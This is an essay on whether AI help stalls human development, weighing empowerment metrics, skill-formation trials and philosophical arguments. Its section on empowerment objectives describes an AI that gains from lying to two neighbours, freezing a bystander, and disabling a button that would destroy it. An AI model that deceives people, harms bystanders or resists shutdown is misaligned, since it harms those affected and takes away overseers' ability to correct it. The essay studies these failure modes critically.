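Suppose half of the eight buttons on Nora's machine are broken. If the AI calculates her empowerment from what she believes, it can raise the figure from 2 bits to 3 by falsely telling her that all eight work. If it calculates from the facts alone, it gains nothing by telling her about a working button she hasn't noticed.

Heitzig and Potham avoid both faults in simple cases by using her beliefs to predict what she will try and the facts to predict whether she'll succeed. Their method would therefore predict that telling her the broken buttons work would lead her to press them and fail, while pointing out a working one would help her.

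But people also have beliefs about one another, and the paper's metric can reward an AI for making those beliefs false. In a version of the paper's example set in the town, Ruth and Tom are building boats, and each can share their tools or keep them. If both share, each has a 3/4 chance of finishing. If one keeps the tools while the other shares, the one who keeps them is certain to finish and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both keep them, each has a 1/6 chance. When each knows what the other will do, one shares and the other keeps. If the AI convinces each of them that the other will keep the tools, both will share, because a 1/3 chance is better than 1/6. Each then has a 3/4 chance, which scores higher on the AI's objective than the unequal result, so the AI has a reason to lie to both.

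Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect each other to do and what they will actually do. The penalty would discourage small lies, but a large enough gain in power could still outweigh it. A flat ban on lying would be safer, though it would have to come from outside the metric.

### One person's options against another's

Most of these assistants operate in a world with only one person, the user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant doesn't serve. They generated 400 small grids with boxes and walls, trained an assistant to help the user, and compared the bystander's influence over what happened to her with the influence she would have if the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which she had less influence with the trained assistant.

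| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant never had a reason to harm the bystander, but in one grid it stopped on the square she was trying to reach, and in another it left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When it could freeze her, the assistant pursuing the user's goal did so whenever she moved near the user. The empowerment version had less reason to freeze her, probably because its calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random. Empowerment did better than goal inference throughout, though the first two differences are small enough to be chance. The grids are tiny and the assistant looks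 only three steps ahead, so the percentages don't show how often this would happen in a real town.

Yang and colleagues then had an assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the original version had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved her goals less often. Yang and colleagues chose to give the two people equal weight, and they say there is no ground truth about whom to put first.

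Heitzig and Potham propose a rule under which an AI tries, at any moment, to keep the sum of everyone's $1/X$ low, where $X$ is the number of goals a person can reach for certain. Helping people who have few options lowers the sum most. If Tom and Ruth can each reach two goals, the sum is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. If Tom loses one of his, his term alone is 1, so no gain to Ruth can bring the sum back down to 1. They conclude that the rule protects a person's last choice from being traded for someone else's gain.

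That protection can fail when the gains are spread across several people. Taking away Tom's last alternative adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to the sum, but raising five neighbours from four goals to eight subtracts $5 \times \tfrac{1}{8}$, which is more. In a town of 1,000, an AI could often find five such neighbours. Designers could forbid the trade, but that would give Tom a right that doesn't depend on the total.

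### Which outcomes count as different

Nora can lay out a pack of cards in about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders. If the AI treats each order as a different outcome, the pack gives her almost 226 bits of empowerment, while a choice among eight careers gives her only 3 bits. An AI that described the world in such fine detail would value the card room above everything else in the town and would place little value on a university.

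Since nobody cares about the order of the cards, the AI could group all those outcomes together, but the number of options would then depend on how it groups outcomes. A music school adds far more options than a card room if the AI counts 30 instruments as 30 outcomes and all card games as one, but fewer if it counts every card game separately and groups all music together. In the experiments, the designers could choose a grouping without controversy because the outcomes were positions on a grid or positions of a spacecraft.

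Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list of possible goals from language models' general knowledge of human goals. The list would reflect what people have written about wanting, and might leave out goals nobody has thought of yet. They also consider giving more plausible goals more weight. In their example of dividing resources between two people, several weightings all led to an equal split, so the choice of weights doesn't always matter. It would matter more if the AI had to choose between a music school and a card room.

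A defender can say that deciding which differences matter is much less ambitious than deciding which lives are best. The AI could count two outcomes as different whenever somebody might reasonably care which one she got. This would exclude the order of the cards without ranking music above bridge. Deciding what somebody might reasonably care about is still a value judgement, and people who care about fine distinctions within their own pastime would have grounds to complain if the AI ignored them. So the formula needs something like the judgements that go into Sen's capability set, though they are harder to see in the formula.

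### Buttons and skills

An AI that maximised people's options would keep adding to them even if nobody in the town asked, so it avoids one fault of serving requests. But it could do this without anybody learning anything. If Nora learns to play eight pieces on the cello, she gains control over eight new outcomes. She gains just as many if the AI gives her eight buttons and plays whichever piece she selects, and she has them this afternoon instead of in three years. Empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's metric can both give these two cases the same score.

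Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could assume it might break down, which would help by making it place more value on what people can do without it. Suppose $\zeta = 2$ and the buttons work only 90% of the time. The buttons then give Nora $\log_2(8 \times 0.81)$, or about 2.7 bits, while her own skill gives her 3 bits if it never fails. At 99% reliability the buttons give 2.97 bits, so the more reliable the AI gets, the less reason it has to teach her. Even if it did teach her, she could choose not to play the cello, and her options would be as wide as before. The approach therefore fails the stagnation test, since people can keep gaining options while their abilities and interests stay the same.

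Whether the AI passes the paternalism test depends on what it does to raise the number. Unlocking a door passes easily, but blocking a vow, unsettling a habit or deceiving two neighbours for their own good does not. Heitzig and Potham also find that their AI would usually leave people a button that paused it but disable one that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently reduce people's options. It might disable both if people could do almost nothing without it, which is nearly the case in the town.

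The AI could pass if its designers let it add options but required it to tell the truth, respect a person's confirmed decision to give up options, and leave the off-switch alone. These requirements would have to be fixed limits, because if the formula weighed them against options, a large enough gain in options could override any of them.

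## Does help on request stop people developing?

An AI that does what people ask will let their development stop only if they stop asking for things that develop them. Whether they would stop asking is a question of fact, and supporters of each position answer it differently.

A preferentist who thinks that wants keep growing predicts that people will ask for growth, and that if they lose an ability they value by relying on the AI, they will notice and ask for practice. A perfectionist predicts that some people will take lessons, as the 100 do, but that most won't ask enough, because they will choose the easier option whenever the AI offers one. A defender of capabilities thinks opportunity is enough, because people with access to teaching, time and money will take up demanding pursuits in sufficient numbers, whether or not they would have asked for them.

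The preferentist is right only if people ask for help with something demanding and the help makes them better at it. In most experiments the researchers chose the task, so the results are mainly evidence about whether help makes people better. None of these experiments ran long enough to detect a lasting halt in people's development.

### Learning with an AI that gives answers

People can do better work with an AI without learning anything. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) therefore separates what people produce with AI from what they can do later without it. One can improve while the other gets worse, because people often learn more durably when they make the effort to recall things and correct their own mistakes, and an AI can remove that effort.

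Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld solutions, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

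Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about as well as students without AI on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, although Fan cautions that not detecting a deficit does not prove there was none. The hints also produced no extra learning measurable on the exam.

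Students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, including high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Someone who thinks she has learned the material has no reason to ask for more practice. This counts against the preferentist's expectation that people will notice when help is holding them back.

This result is far from showing that the students stopped developing. They may have scored lower on the exam because they learned more slowly, and they used the chatbot for only a few hours. They also didn't choose the subject, and may have cared more about finishing the problems than about understanding them.

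In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people with more reason to care about learning. In the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers had to learn Trio, a programming library new to all of them, by completing two coding tasks (InfoQ, 2026). Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so on average they learned less and saved little or no time.

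Within the AI group, engineers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This suggests that people can request help and still learn. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the better ones may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came too soon to show whether the lower scorers would have caught up after a month of ordinary work.

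### Help that makes people better

Later trials have found effects in both directions. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found harm in several experiments on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Fan also reviews a trial by Barcaui that found harm, and trials by Contractor and Reyes and by Kumar and colleagues that found benefits.

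| Trial | Participants | Help from the AI | Results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui (2025) | 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot for studying | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Liu | 1,222 adults | Immediate answers to problems | About 0.42 standard deviations lower, and more people gave up |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 students | Assistant they could use as they liked | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain left after a week |
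| Kumar and colleagues (2026) | 968 adults | Feedback on their own attempts at empathetic communication | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.42 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th, and a gain of 0.27 moves her to about the 61st. Both effects are large enough to matter in a classroom.

The results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. In Liu's trials, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains went mostly to students who had the assistant explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. These patterns also reflect how people chose to use the AI, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned groups.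 But Kumar and colleagues assigned the form of help, and people improved a great deal when they did the work and the AI judged it.

An assistant can also hold back too much. Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students for a semester and found that the odds of revising their work were about three times as high for those who got direct suggestions as for those who got only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts. So if Nora asks about a rock and the AI replies only with questions, she may learn less than if it had told her something about the rock.

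These findings refute the broad claim that help on request must stop people learning, but they support a narrower worry that the most convenient help is often the least instructive. Many AI companies now offer learning modes that give hints first, and Laukkonen and colleagues want people to be able to choose systems that foster their long-term development. However, Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether any of these modes improved learning. The wider evidence is also weak. Liang and colleagues reviewed 56 studies and found the best results where people kept most of the control, but only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

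A study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform comes closer to everyday use, because nobody assigned the students an assistant. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve. They remembered less on supervised tests but scored higher on unsupervised ones, presumably because some of them were using AI. This fits the perfectionist's prediction better than the preferentist's. But other things also changed over the same period, and FutureEd notes that the June 2026 working paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The students were also doing assigned coursework, and someone who avoids a compulsory algebra problem might work hard at something she had chosen.

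### Losing a skill one already has

Stagnation could also begin with people losing abilities they already have. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths inside the bowel. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, so researchers can check whether doctors who have used it find fewer growths without it than they did before.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.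 The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

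| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. They also seemed to do better afterwards than before, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients. So the software taught them nothing detectable and didn't make them worse. However, the study was small, and its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, but they compared only six doctors.

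The loss is therefore possible but not established. If it is real, it affects one narrow skill, not what Ferdman calls a core capacity. Hospitals can also detect it, since Norway, for example, keeps a national registry of how often doctors find polyps. A hospital that saw a decline could have its doctors practise without the software. Fan knows of no comparable record for the general-purpose assistants that people use to write, plan and make decisions, so a town could lose much of its ability to do those things before anyone measured the loss.

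### What people ask for and approve of

Some people ask AI to help them grow. In a survey for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 developers, an overwhelming majority of those who answered, said they used AI to learn new technologies. The AI company Anthropic found more mixed use among students when it sorted 574,740 of their conversations with its assistant, Claude. Fan reports that in about 47% of these conversations, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Students also delegated creating and analysing far more often than simpler work. However, the conversations don't show what the students learned.

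An AI that serves requests also needs to know whether its help was welcome. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust the obvious evidence, user ratings. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that might "disempower" the user, meaning that they could leave her with false beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. Some users, for example, asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, sent them, and came back for the next one.

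Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. A Claude model classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

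Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe. Approval was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user had acted against her values or given up her own moral judgement. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People's later judgement therefore corrects some of these harms, as a defender of idealised preferences would hope, but only when they realise what has happened.

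An AI that aimed for approval might therefore encourage people to depend on it, and their approval would then seem to justify this, much as Nora's ratings did after five years of comfort. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry on 360 invented prompts. They had a Claude model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one scored highest by a standard preference model, which predicts what people will prefer. Choosing replies this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. So training with such a preference model needn't make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to reduce it.

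In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This might be because people had come to depend more on AI, or because different people were leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who sent a scripted message later wrote her own. They also don't count the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS, as disempowerment unless it affects how well people perceive the world or live by their values. The low rates therefore don't show that skill loss is rare. The high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, which a preferentist would respect and a perfectionist would consider part of the problem.

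### Money and free time

Exams and employers give students and programmers reasons to learn that the 900 lack. An AI that provided for everyone would remove much of that pressure. Researchers can't yet observe a whole population provided for in this way, but a large trial of guaranteed income shows what some people did when the pressure eased a little. According to CBS News' *Here's what a Sam Altman-backed basic income experiment found*, one thing Altman, a founder of OpenAI, wanted to know was whether people given free money would sit around and play video games.

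*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial, which the research organisation OpenResearch helped to run in two American states. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40%. They used a phone app to record how they spent their time.

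Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Leisure increased more than any other use of their time. The researchers could rule out even small changes in the time people spent on self-improvement, and they found no significant effect on degrees. Participants in their twenties may have got slightly more education, though this could be chance, and older participants, if anything, got less. People became more interested in starting businesses, but there was no clear increase in the number who did.

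This counts against a simple version of the claim that opportunity is enough for people to develop. The money gave people more opportunities, and on average they used them to rest and to buy things. A defender of capabilities can reply that money alone is a poor substitute for teaching suited to a person's abilities. The extra free time was also only about 12 minutes a day, which is little time to learn a difficult skill, and people on low incomes may have badly needed the rest.

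The results give the preferentist little support either. She expects people to grow restless with comfort and look for something new. Participants reported greater well-being in the first year, but when this faded in the second and third, they didn't turn to study. The perfectionist can't point to any decline, though, since people spent no less time improving themselves than before. They also kept most of their working hours, along with whatever they learned at work. An AI that made work unnecessary would take away both, and we can't tell from a three-year payment to individuals how people would live if all their neighbours had stopped working too.

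### A trial that could decide between the predictions

Fan proposes a study that would fill the largest gap in the evidence on learning. With students' consent, researchers would link their conversations with an AI to their results on tests taken without it. Students would take these tests, which would include unfamiliar problems, before using the AI, soon afterwards and again after a delay. In a companion experiment, researchers would randomly assign students assistants, some of which give answers while others give hints, comment on attempts or grade them. They would also record how students used each assistant, because a student can ignore a hint and wait for the next one.

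This would show whether help leaves students more able or less. But students already have to learn something, so it wouldn't show whether contented adults would begin anything new. For that, researchers would have to assign different AIs to whole towns, since people learn from their neighbours and nobody can join an orchestra alone. The positions predict different results:

| What the AI does | Preferentist | Perfectionist | Defender of capabilities |
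|---|---|---|---|
| Serves requests | Growth continues | Growth stalls | Growth may stall |
| Serves requests, keeps teachers and workshops available, and tells people about them | Growth continues | Growth stalls | Growth continues |
| Steers people towards demanding pursuits | Growth continues, with little or no advantage | Growth continues | Growth continues, with little or no advantage |

Every year, the researchers would test a random sample of residents, who would not be allowed to use AI during the tests. The tests would cover the skills people had at the start, any they had taken up since, and their ability to reason and make decisions. They would have to give credit for expertise at bridge as well as at the cello, or they would favour the perfectionist's tastes. The researchers would compare the results with those from towns without such an AI, to see how much people develop without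 it.

The trial would have to be large. Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary use, which is much less than in most of the experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each. That is 98 people if $d = 0.4$ but 1,568 if $d = 0.1$. People in the same town also resemble one another, so each adds less information than a stranger would. If 2% of the variation in scores lies between towns and the researchers test 100 people in each, they need about three times as many people, or 47 towns for each kind of AI.

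Five years might be enough to detect a slowdown, but people who had stopped learning could start again later, and their children might want different things. To find out whether the slowdown was temporary, the researchers would have to keep testing until the children who grew up with each kind of AI were adults.

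## Would it be a loss if contented people stopped developing?

Suppose the perfectionist's prediction comes true. Fifty years from now the last musician in the town has died, everyone plays cards, and everyone is content. Premise 4 of the dilemma implies that this is a serious loss even though nobody minds it. Someone who accepts that premise may be relying on any of three claims:

- The process claim: growing is good in itself.
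- The level claim: more ability or understanding is good, however a person came by it.
- The correction claim: people have to keep growing in order to find and correct their mistakes.

These claims have different implications if the AI can put five years of geology into Nora's head overnight. If the level claim is right, she is as well off as if she had studied. If the process claim is right, she has missed five years of something good. If the correction claim is right, whether she has benefited depends on whether she can now spot mistakes she would otherwise have missed.

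On its own, the process claim implies that Nora would be better off if the AI erased her geology every winter and let her learn it again every spring than if she learned it once and kept it. She would grow every year of her life but never get beyond the first-year course, and few people would think that better. A defender can say that growth counts only when it builds on earlier growth, but then much of its value seems to come from where it leads. The remaining support for the process claim is the common feeling that a life which improves is better than one which declines, even if both contain the same amount of understanding overall. Someone who would still feel this if the person in decline never noticed has some reason to accept the claim.

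### The experience machine

The best-known argument that contentment is not enough comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she feels as though she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. In his 1989 version, she enters for life and forgets that she did. She need not stay outside to help other people, because they can have machines too. Nozick expected most people to refuse because he thought they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

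Nozick was arguing against theories on which how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside. Preference satisfaction is not one of them, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants if she only seems to write one. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, a minority of people do want to enter the machine, and preference satisfaction implies that they would be better off in it. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt that the 900 are well off merely because they have the life they want.

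Nozick's example is not a strong reason to accept the level claim, because the town is very different from the tank. The card players really play cards with real friends, and they know what they are doing. They could agree with everything Nozick said and go on playing. The example supports the claim only indirectly, by making it more plausible that something besides contentment matters.

How much people's refusal supports this view depends on why they refuse. Most people care about reality, and the best explanation may be that reality is worth caring about, although their caring does not prove it. Experiments since 2010 have tested some rival explanations.

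### Who would leave the machine?

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice in 2010. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. One group of students heard nothing about their real life. Another heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third that they were in a maximum-security prison.

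Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tested Nozick's original question and a new story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. He must now choose the machine or reality for good. When people choose for a stranger who has lived both ways, attachment to the way things are should influence them less. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

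| Choice | People asked | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Leave it for a millionaire's life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Leave it for prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 students | 45% |
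| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 adults online | 90% |

De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in Nozick's experience machine and could leave. Only about half wanted to, even when leaving meant being rich in Monaco. If people refused to enter the machine only because they valued reality, most should have wanted to leave it. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. When he added that life outside was nothing like the life people had known, 59% chose to stay.

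These results are weaker than they look. De Brigard's groups were so small that the 54% could easily be out by 20 points, and he never asked them Nozick's original question. The 13% that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as his result comes from the prison version alone, where people had an obvious reason to stay. Rowland points out that the reversed story also biases people towards the machine, because the machine is now the status quo. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard suggests that risk aversion may also influence people's answers.

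Some of the apparent bias may also be loyalty to family and friends. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults whether they should enter a machine that serves only one person, and 42% said yes. Another 101 people were told that all their family and friends had entered machines of their own, and 68% said yes. Wanting to stay with one's family is not irrational, and people who left De Brigard's machine would have lost everyone they knew.

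Boris's story removes some of these distortions, but it makes the machine far more enjoyable than reality. Someone could value reality and still think Boris should take so large a gain in happiness. Rowland's version supports this reading, since nine in ten people chose reality when Boris would be no less happy there. The encyclopedia's objection is that people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

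In Rowland's version, choosing reality means giving up no happiness, so even a person who was 99% sure that only happiness matters should choose it, in case she is wrong. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but does not show how much. *How to Use the Experience Machine* (Lin 2015) similarly concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

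Status quo bias also complicates judgements about the town. The card players may favour cards, and the musicians may admire musicianship, because that is what they are used to. Researchers could adapt Boris's story to a stranger who has spent alternate years on cards and on study, and been equally happy with both. The level claim would gain support if both groups chose study for him, but if each group chose its own way of life, their answers would seem to reflect habit.

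Hindriks and Douven (2018) came closer to testing ability. When they replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, perhaps because the pill doesn't cut people off from the real world. They also asked about a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, and 89% would take it. Most people apparently don't insist on improving by their own efforts, which counts a little against the process claim. This result is weaker evidence for the level claim, because people may have wanted better functioning as a means to other things.

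### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill would ask people who know both kinds of life. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He believed that such people prefer pleasures that use the higher faculties. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

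A preferentist can't easily dismiss this argument, since it appeals to preferences. Most of the card players have never seriously tried anything else, so their preference for cards is poorly informed. But competent judges tend to be self-selected. Suppose 100 townspeople take up the cello, 70 of them go back to cards within a year, and 28 of the 30 who persist come to prefer the cello. Then 93% of those who persisted prefer it, which Mill could call almost all, but the figure may be as low as 28% among everyone who tried it.

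Mill thought that people who fall back on lower pleasures have usually lost the capacity for higher ones, often because they lacked the time or opportunity to exercise it. That is surely true of some. But if we assume it of everyone who gives up the cello, then nobody's decision to give it up could count as evidence that playing it is not a higher pleasure.

Practice also changes the judges who persist. After five years of study, Nora would rate study at 9 and comfort at 4, partly because those years would have changed what she enjoys. Five years of tournament bridge might raise her rating of bridge just as much. A fairer test would have volunteers live each life for several years, in random order, and would include the answers of those who quit. If a large majority preferred the demanding life regardless of the order, a preferentist should concede that many contented people are missing something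 by their own standards. If opinion divided evenly, Mill's argument would fail, but Hurka's version of the level claim would survive because he never made the value of understanding depend on anyone's preference for it.

Mill's words "any amount" are also hard to defend. Parfit similarly suggested that a change could be for the worse, despite a great net benefit to people, if one of the best things in life were lost. On that view, no number of pleasant card evenings could make up for the end of great music performances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque, but not infinitely better. If the best things are only somewhat better than the next best, enough pleasant card evenings could outweigh the loss of the music.

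### Nobody to complain

If everyone in the town stays content, nobody there has grounds to complain that they stopped developing. Even Nora has none, because the self who would have loved geology never exists. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a more precise version of this idea, a "preference-affecting" view on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but creating a new preference and then satisfying it has no value of its own.

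The essay's main example, adapted from Richard Arneson, is a pill offered to a happily married philosopher who loves his friends and mountain biking. The pill would make him abandon his marriage, his friends and biking to spend his life reading science. He would be more satisfied and understand more about the world. The essay argues that taking the pill would still be worse for him, because his new life would be worse when judged by the attitudes he already has.

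A perfectionist can agree that he shouldn't take the pill, because he would lose his marriage and his friendships, so the example doesn't refute the level claim. But if the preference-affecting view is correct, a card player who has never cared about geology loses nothing by remaining ignorant of it, or by coming to enjoy it while keeping his cards and his friends. The view permits growth but gives no reason to promote it when it would serve none of his existing wants.

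People who find the halt sad may also be mistaking their own tastes for everyone's good. Mill began learning Greek at three, and the philosophers who write about human development have mostly chosen to spend their lives on difficult ideas. Someone who loves playing cards could equally pity them for missing evenings of cards. Philosophical training may not do much to correct this bias. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr (2018) found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the experience machine were only slightly more consistent than other people's. An ambitious person's sadness is therefore weak evidence for the level claim, though the claim may still be true. The same judgement would be more persuasive from people without such ambitions.

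The absence of complaints isn't decisive, though. Thomas Nagel described an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, yet most people think something terrible has happened to him. A preferentist can say that the injury destroyed plans he cared about, whereas the card players have suffered no such decline.

Under Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "reversal test" for status quo bias, someone who thinks that raising people's abilities would do no good but lowering them would do harm must give a reason to think that the present level happens to be the right one. The preferentist has a reason, because the card players do not want to become less able. Lowering their abilities would frustrate that want, while raising them would satisfy none.

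### What the next generation inherits

That reason does not extend to people who have no wants yet. Suppose the AI can raise the town's next children to love music and science, to live as their parents do, or to want nothing beyond warm baths and simple tunes, and that they would be equally content in each case. None of these upbringings frustrates a preference the children already have, so a preferentist who counts only existing preferences can't explain why the third would be worse for them.

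She could appeal to the parents, who would probably be horrified. But the decline might be gradual. If each generation were content for its children to understand 95% as much as it did, the twentieth generation would understand about 38% as much as the first, though each set of parents would have seen only a small drop. Anyone who regrets that outcome should probably accept some version of the level claim, because the twentieth generation is content and never had the abilities it lacks, while anyone who doesn't regret it has good reason to reject the claim.

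The twentieth generation might not be able to say that their ancestors made them worse off, because different choices would have led to different marriages and different children, and these particular people would never have existed. But by the same reasoning, we could excuse ancestors who left them a poisoned river, and few people would accept that. So "no one is wronged" is a less reliable test across generations than it is for Nora.

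The present generation also determines how easily later ones can change course. Descendants who inherit music and science can give them up within a few years, but rebuilding them once they are lost might take decades. Someone who can't decide whether the level claim is true therefore has a reason to pass music and science on.

### Mistakes that contented people would not notice

A preferentist can reject both the process claim and the level claim and still worry about mistakes. The essay on preference-affecting views accepts that people can be wrong about their own good, even by their own standards. They may misjudge what will happen or how they will feel about it, treat their future selves unfairly, or neglect some of the things they care about. Suppose the card players drink from a well whose water is slowly damaging their hearts, and they want the water only because they think it is harmless.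 If nobody studies water, an AI that only fulfils their requests will help shorten their lives against their wishes, much as the humans in Conitzer's opening memoir let the ants die.

Other mistakes harm those whose objections the town doesn't count. If the townspeople keep hens in tiny cages and believe that hens don't matter, "nobody minds" means only that no person objects. People who had stopped thinking about ethics would be unlikely to discover the mistake, and their contentment wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

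A capable AI could find many mistakes for people. It could test the well and tell them the result, so nobody would need to learn chemistry. The correction claim is much weaker for errors of this kind than for errors in the AI's own objective. An AI that reliably does what its designers built it to do may not notice that they gave it the wrong objective. If they told it to count only human wants, it has no reason to report the cages as a problem. Somebody else has to question the objective, and people can do that only if they can still reason about what an AI should value.

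Not everyone would have to take part. Suppose each critic in the town has a 5% chance per year of noticing a particular mistake of this kind, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ critics notices it is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is about 99.4% for 100 critics, 40% for ten, and zero for none. Adding the other 900 people would make almost no difference. So the correction claim supports keeping enough capable critics, and making sure that others listen to them, but it gives little reason for Nora to study geology. The critics also have to be independent. If they all learned to think from the same AI, they might share its blind spots, and 100 of them could do little better than one.

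If the AI had a long record of finding every serious mistake that people found, and many others, a reasonable person should worry less about relying on it. She should want more critics if people kept finding mistakes that it had missed, especially about its purpose. But the record would stop being informative once people stopped looking for mistakes, because nobody could then tell whether the AI had missed nothing or its failures had gone unnoticed.

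### When there is little left to learn

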